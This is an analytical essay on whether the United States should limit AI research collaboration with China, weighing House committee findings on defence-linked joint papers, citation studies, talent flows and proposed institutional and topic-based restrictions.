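Their fear of foreign recruitment has some basis. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024) that 37% of the AI scientists who moved from China to the United States went to one of the world's top 100 institutions, compared with 20% of those who moved the other way. However, the scientists who moved to China were on average more experienced and productive than those who left for the United States, so China was gaining established scientists as well as losing younger ones. The data end in 2021.

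Beijing can also point to American proposals for commercial spying. In late 2026 David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should drop its long-standing ban on using intelligence to help American companies, according to the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika. Such a proposal could give Chinese officials a reason to ask what DeepSeek's engineers discuss at conferences.

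Outsiders don't know how much leaks have harmed Chinese AI companies. The best-known case, Manus, was the sale of a company and didn't depend on researchers talking too freely.

China's public position is harder to reconcile with its own travel limits. In October 2026 its commerce ministry accused Washington of forcing American institutions to take sides and said scientific cooperation served both countries, according to The Straits Times' *China says US should stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions*.

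### How many joint papers have military links?

The House Select Committee on China found about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved Chinese institutions. Over 700 of them had a partner in what the committee calls China's "defense research and industrial base". Its press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), puts the number of papers with such partners at about 800 and the funding at more than $2.5 billion. The $2.5 billion appears to be the value of whole projects, so it doesn't show how much money paid for joint work or how much reached China.

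The figures for the Energy Department look similar. *Containment Breach*, by the House Select Committee on China, counts about 4,350 joint papers over the same two years, about 2,200 of them with defence-linked partners.

The share is about half in both counts, partly because the category is broad. It includes military universities and weapons makers, but also every university that China's defence science agency helps to run. One of these is Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a large institution with a medical school, so a joint paper on cancer could fit the definition even if none of its authors had ever worked with the military.

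The 1,400 Pentagon-funded papers are also a small part of joint research. The two countries published about 45,000 joint papers in 2022, and at that rate the 1,400 would be about 1.6% of two years' output.

None of these totals is for AI alone. WIRED found 141 joint papers at NeurIPS in 2025. If half of them had a defence-linked partner, that would be about 70 papers. But the committee's figure of one half comes from research funded by the Pentagon and the Energy Department, so the share in AI could be quite different. Checking the affiliations on the 141 papers against the committee's definition could settle this.

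### What harm has contact done?

The most troubling evidence concerns a 12-year materials science partnership between a Chinese institution and an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research. Documents obtained by the committee and attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering credit the partnership with helping China develop materials for advanced weapons and narrow its technology gap with other countries. Officials may exaggerate the results of a project they praise, but this claim of military benefit comes from the side that received it.

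The committee's AI evidence is weaker. One of its cases is a 2025 paper on Markov decision processes, a mathematical way to describe a series of choices under uncertainty. Its authors worked at the University of Texas at Austin, Arizona State University, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang University, one of the "Seven Sons" universities, which have close military ties. A US Navy grant for planning missions by swarms of autonomous systems helped pay for the research.

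The grant's purpose was plainly military, and it is fair to ask why Beihang was involved. But Markov decision processes have been in textbooks for decades, and companies use them to manage inventory. The committee lists possible military uses but names no Chinese programme that used the paper. It also thinks the work may have violated the Wolf Amendment, a law that restricts NASA-funded cooperation with China. If so, the universities' checks failed, even if no harm followed.

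Supporters of limits can reply that armies don't announce where their methods come from, so anyone who waits for proof will act too late. This is a good reason to keep Beihang away from research on drone swarms. But it doesn't show how large the risk is, and on its own it would justify ending all contact.

### Other ways to get the same knowledge

A ban on joint papers slows a rival only if the rival can't easily learn the same things another way. Suppose a Chinese laboratory needs eight months to develop a training method alone, five if it can read an American paper on it, and four if it works with the American researchers. Ending the partnership would then delay the laboratory by one month. The delay would be four months only if the Americans also stopped publishing.

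The most valuable AI knowledge is inside companies that publish little of it, so limits on university co-authorship hardly protect it. A Chinese developer can ask an American company's model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers. It can also hire someone who worked at the company, or steal files. To prevent this, the company has to check who uses its models and which employees can copy its data.

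Joint work can't have been the main source of China's rise in AI either. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* reports that Chinese authors worked without foreign partners on more than 70% of the papers and with Americans on under 12%. The joint papers with Americans may have mattered out of proportion to their number if their authors went on to teach other researchers.

Theft may be less useful than people assume. According to the reply to Cohen summarised by Minval Politika, few serious studies measure what China has gained from stealing technology, and some count the victims' losses instead. The reply cites 2019 work by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who found that stolen designs often disappoint because success depends on the practical knowledge of experienced engineers.

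If stolen files are of little use without people who can explain them, the case for limiting contact is stronger, because those people become more valuable and a long joint project is one way to reach them. Long visits would also be a bigger worry than co-authorship by email.

### What the United States gains from joint work

Joint US–China AI papers attract more citations than comparable papers from either country alone. AlShebli and colleagues used the last author's institution to decide which country had led each paper. They matched joint papers with single-country papers that had the same year, team size and last-author institution, and compared citations over the first two years.

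Chinese-led papers did better with American co-authors throughout 2000–2021. For American-led papers, having a Chinese co-author made no difference in the first decade but was associated with a significant gain in the last five years. The advantage was larger in AI than in the seven other computer science fields the study tested.

Stronger researchers may find foreign partners more easily, so AlShebli and colleagues also compared papers with the same last author, and the advantage remained. This accounts for differences between the people who led the papers, but a professor might still save her best ideas for her foreign colleagues. Her Chinese co-author may also be better than anyone she could have found at home, which would be a real benefit of contact.

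Joint papers might also get more citations because people in two countries know the authors. To test this, the study left out citations from the country that led each paper. For an American-led paper, that removes American citations but keeps Chinese ones, including those from the Chinese co-author's friends. Part of the American gain could therefore come from publicity rather than quality.

Joint papers also appeared more often at the five leading AI conferences, where reviewers don't see the authors' names. That makes publicity a less likely explanation, but the comparison doesn't adjust for team size or institution.

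The gains from collaboration don't clearly favour China. In an analysis they call exploratory, AlShebli and colleagues found that American researchers had more impact with China than with any other partner country compared, while Chinese researchers had more impact with several other partners, including Britain and Canada, than with the United States. *Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration*, from Georgetown University's CSET, covers all fields from 2010 to 2019 and finds that removing joint papers from the count lowers the output of China's partners disproportionately compared with China's own. But it is unrealistic to assume that the researchers would have written nothing in place of those papers.

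People who favour limits can reasonably reply that citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, while a government may care more about which country gets ahead. If working with Americans makes a Chinese military-linked laboratory better at AI, the scientific benefit is also a security risk. American researchers also had more impact when they worked with researchers in Britain, Canada and Australia, so those partnerships could replace some of what they lost by working less with China.

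Chinese-trained researchers are harder to replace. More than a third of the leading AI researchers at US institutions earned their first degree in China. The Quincy Institute argues that talent helps whichever country has the institutions to use it, and that openness has given the United States a decisive advantage.

In practice, it would be difficult for the United States to welcome scientists from China while banning joint projects with the institutions they left, as a supporter of limits might propose. Among AI scientists in the United States who had moved from China, about 42% of papers had a co-author in China, according to AlShebli and colleagues, compared with 1.5% for otherwise similar scientists who had not moved from China. A ban on joint papers would therefore mostly affect the people the country wants to keep.

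The House committee denies that such measures discriminate, saying that Washington targets harmful activities while Beijing singles out people of Chinese descent. In ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* (2025), Yaqiu Wang accepts that Chinese espionage is a real threat but warns against wrongful persecution. Evidence from the China Initiative supports her warning, since many researchers who were never under investigation changed their behavior.

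### Broad limits and narrow ones

The White House budget office has made the broadest proposal. It would in effect extend the Wolf Amendment's restrictions from NASA to all federal research funding starting in December 2026, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists*, which cites the Washington Post. About 88% of the 50,000 public comments the Post analysed were negative, though people who dislike a rule are more likely to comment on it.

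Some limits apply to listed institutions, but the lists can become very broad. The Pentagon's list names 88 Chinese institutions, and a Republican lawmaker has asked it to add 58 universities and 62 laboratories. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026) describes the National Science Foundation's ban as covering nearly all Chinese research institutions, although the ban formally applies to those on restricted lists.

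The penalties can also reach well beyond the project that broke the rules. The Straits Times reports that the Pentagon cannot fund any entity that works with a listed university. In summer 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to audit their foreign ties or risk losing future research money, according to Global Times' *Pentagon orders 30 universities to scrutinize ties with Chinese research partners*. By October the Pentagon was reporting that several had ended all cooperation with listed institutions, according to Global Times' *MOFCOM slams US curbs on research ties with China, vows necessary countermeasures*.

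Some security measures do little to reduce contact. The House Select Committee on China's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* lists a shared store of risk reviews among the changes that followed the committee's report. Previously, one Pentagon office could assess a researcher without knowing that another had already done so.

Several proposals would sort research by topic. The Quincy Institute's *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* divides joint work into green, yellow and red categories and rules out red projects. *Finding Safe Zones for Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, looks for fields where cooperation promises large gains and can survive political shocks. Chen (2026), in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?*, reports that two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai also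 want narrower collaboration with clear security boundaries.

In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, favours keeping some interaction between American and Chinese AI researchers while limiting China's access to technology that threatens US security.

Even if rules restrict only some research, people may still be wary of collaborations the rules allow. *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, from Stanford's research centre SCCEI, describes surveys that asked about a collaboration with either China or Germany. Among 1,249 American policymakers and foreign policy experts, unconditional support was 28% for the collaboration with China and 68% for the one with Germany. Scientists were also warier of China, even in environmental science, so a green label might not make them comfortable with a Chinese partner.

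### One joint paper under four kinds of limit

Suppose a team at an American university wants to write a paper with a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong, which is on the Pentagon's list. They plan to publish a set of tasks that test whether AI models can break into computer networks, with the scores of ten open-weight models. While working, they would also exchange prompts and software that raise the models' scores, and talk about what failed. The Chinese team could explain how developers in Shanghai test their models and why they publish so little about those tests.

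The main risk is that the unpublished prompts and software reach a military laboratory. The main benefits are that both countries get a test they trust and the Americans learn about Chinese safety practices.

| Limit | What happens to the project | Risk it removes | Benefit it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All joint work with China | It stops | Sharing of hacking tools through joint projects | The common test and the view of Chinese practices |
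| Listed institutions | It stops, but could restart at an unlisted university | A direct route to military laboratories at the listed university | Shanghai Jiao Tong's knowledge and contacts |
| Sensitive topics | It stops, but the teams could test models for false answers instead | Sharing of hacking tools with any Chinese partner | A common test for a dangerous ability |
| Types of contact | It continues, using only material the teams will publish, without laboratory visits | Most sharing of unpublished tools, if the teams obey | Some of the know-how that each side would have gained |

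All four limits affect only what the teams would have told each other, so the Chinese team can still read American papers on testing and use any published tasks.

The choice between a list of restricted institutions and broader limits depends on which part of the security case is most convincing. If the danger comes from military laboratories at particular universities, a list deals with it fairly well. If the Chinese state can demand what any researcher knows, an unlisted partner is hardly safer than a listed one, and only a limit on the topic, the type of contact or all joint work would help.

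For this paper, limiting the types of contact seems best, because it keeps the shared test and most of the conversation while withholding the riskiest material. In a joint project on hypersonic weapons, by contrast, even the results the teams planned to publish could help a rival build them.

Limits on topics and types of contact are harder to enforce than a list. A university lawyer can check a list quickly, but only someone who knows the field can judge whether a prompt is harmless, and nobody can monitor every call between the two teams. A university that could lose its Pentagon funding over one mistake will probably refuse the paper whatever its topic, so narrow limits would also need penalties that apply only to the project involved.
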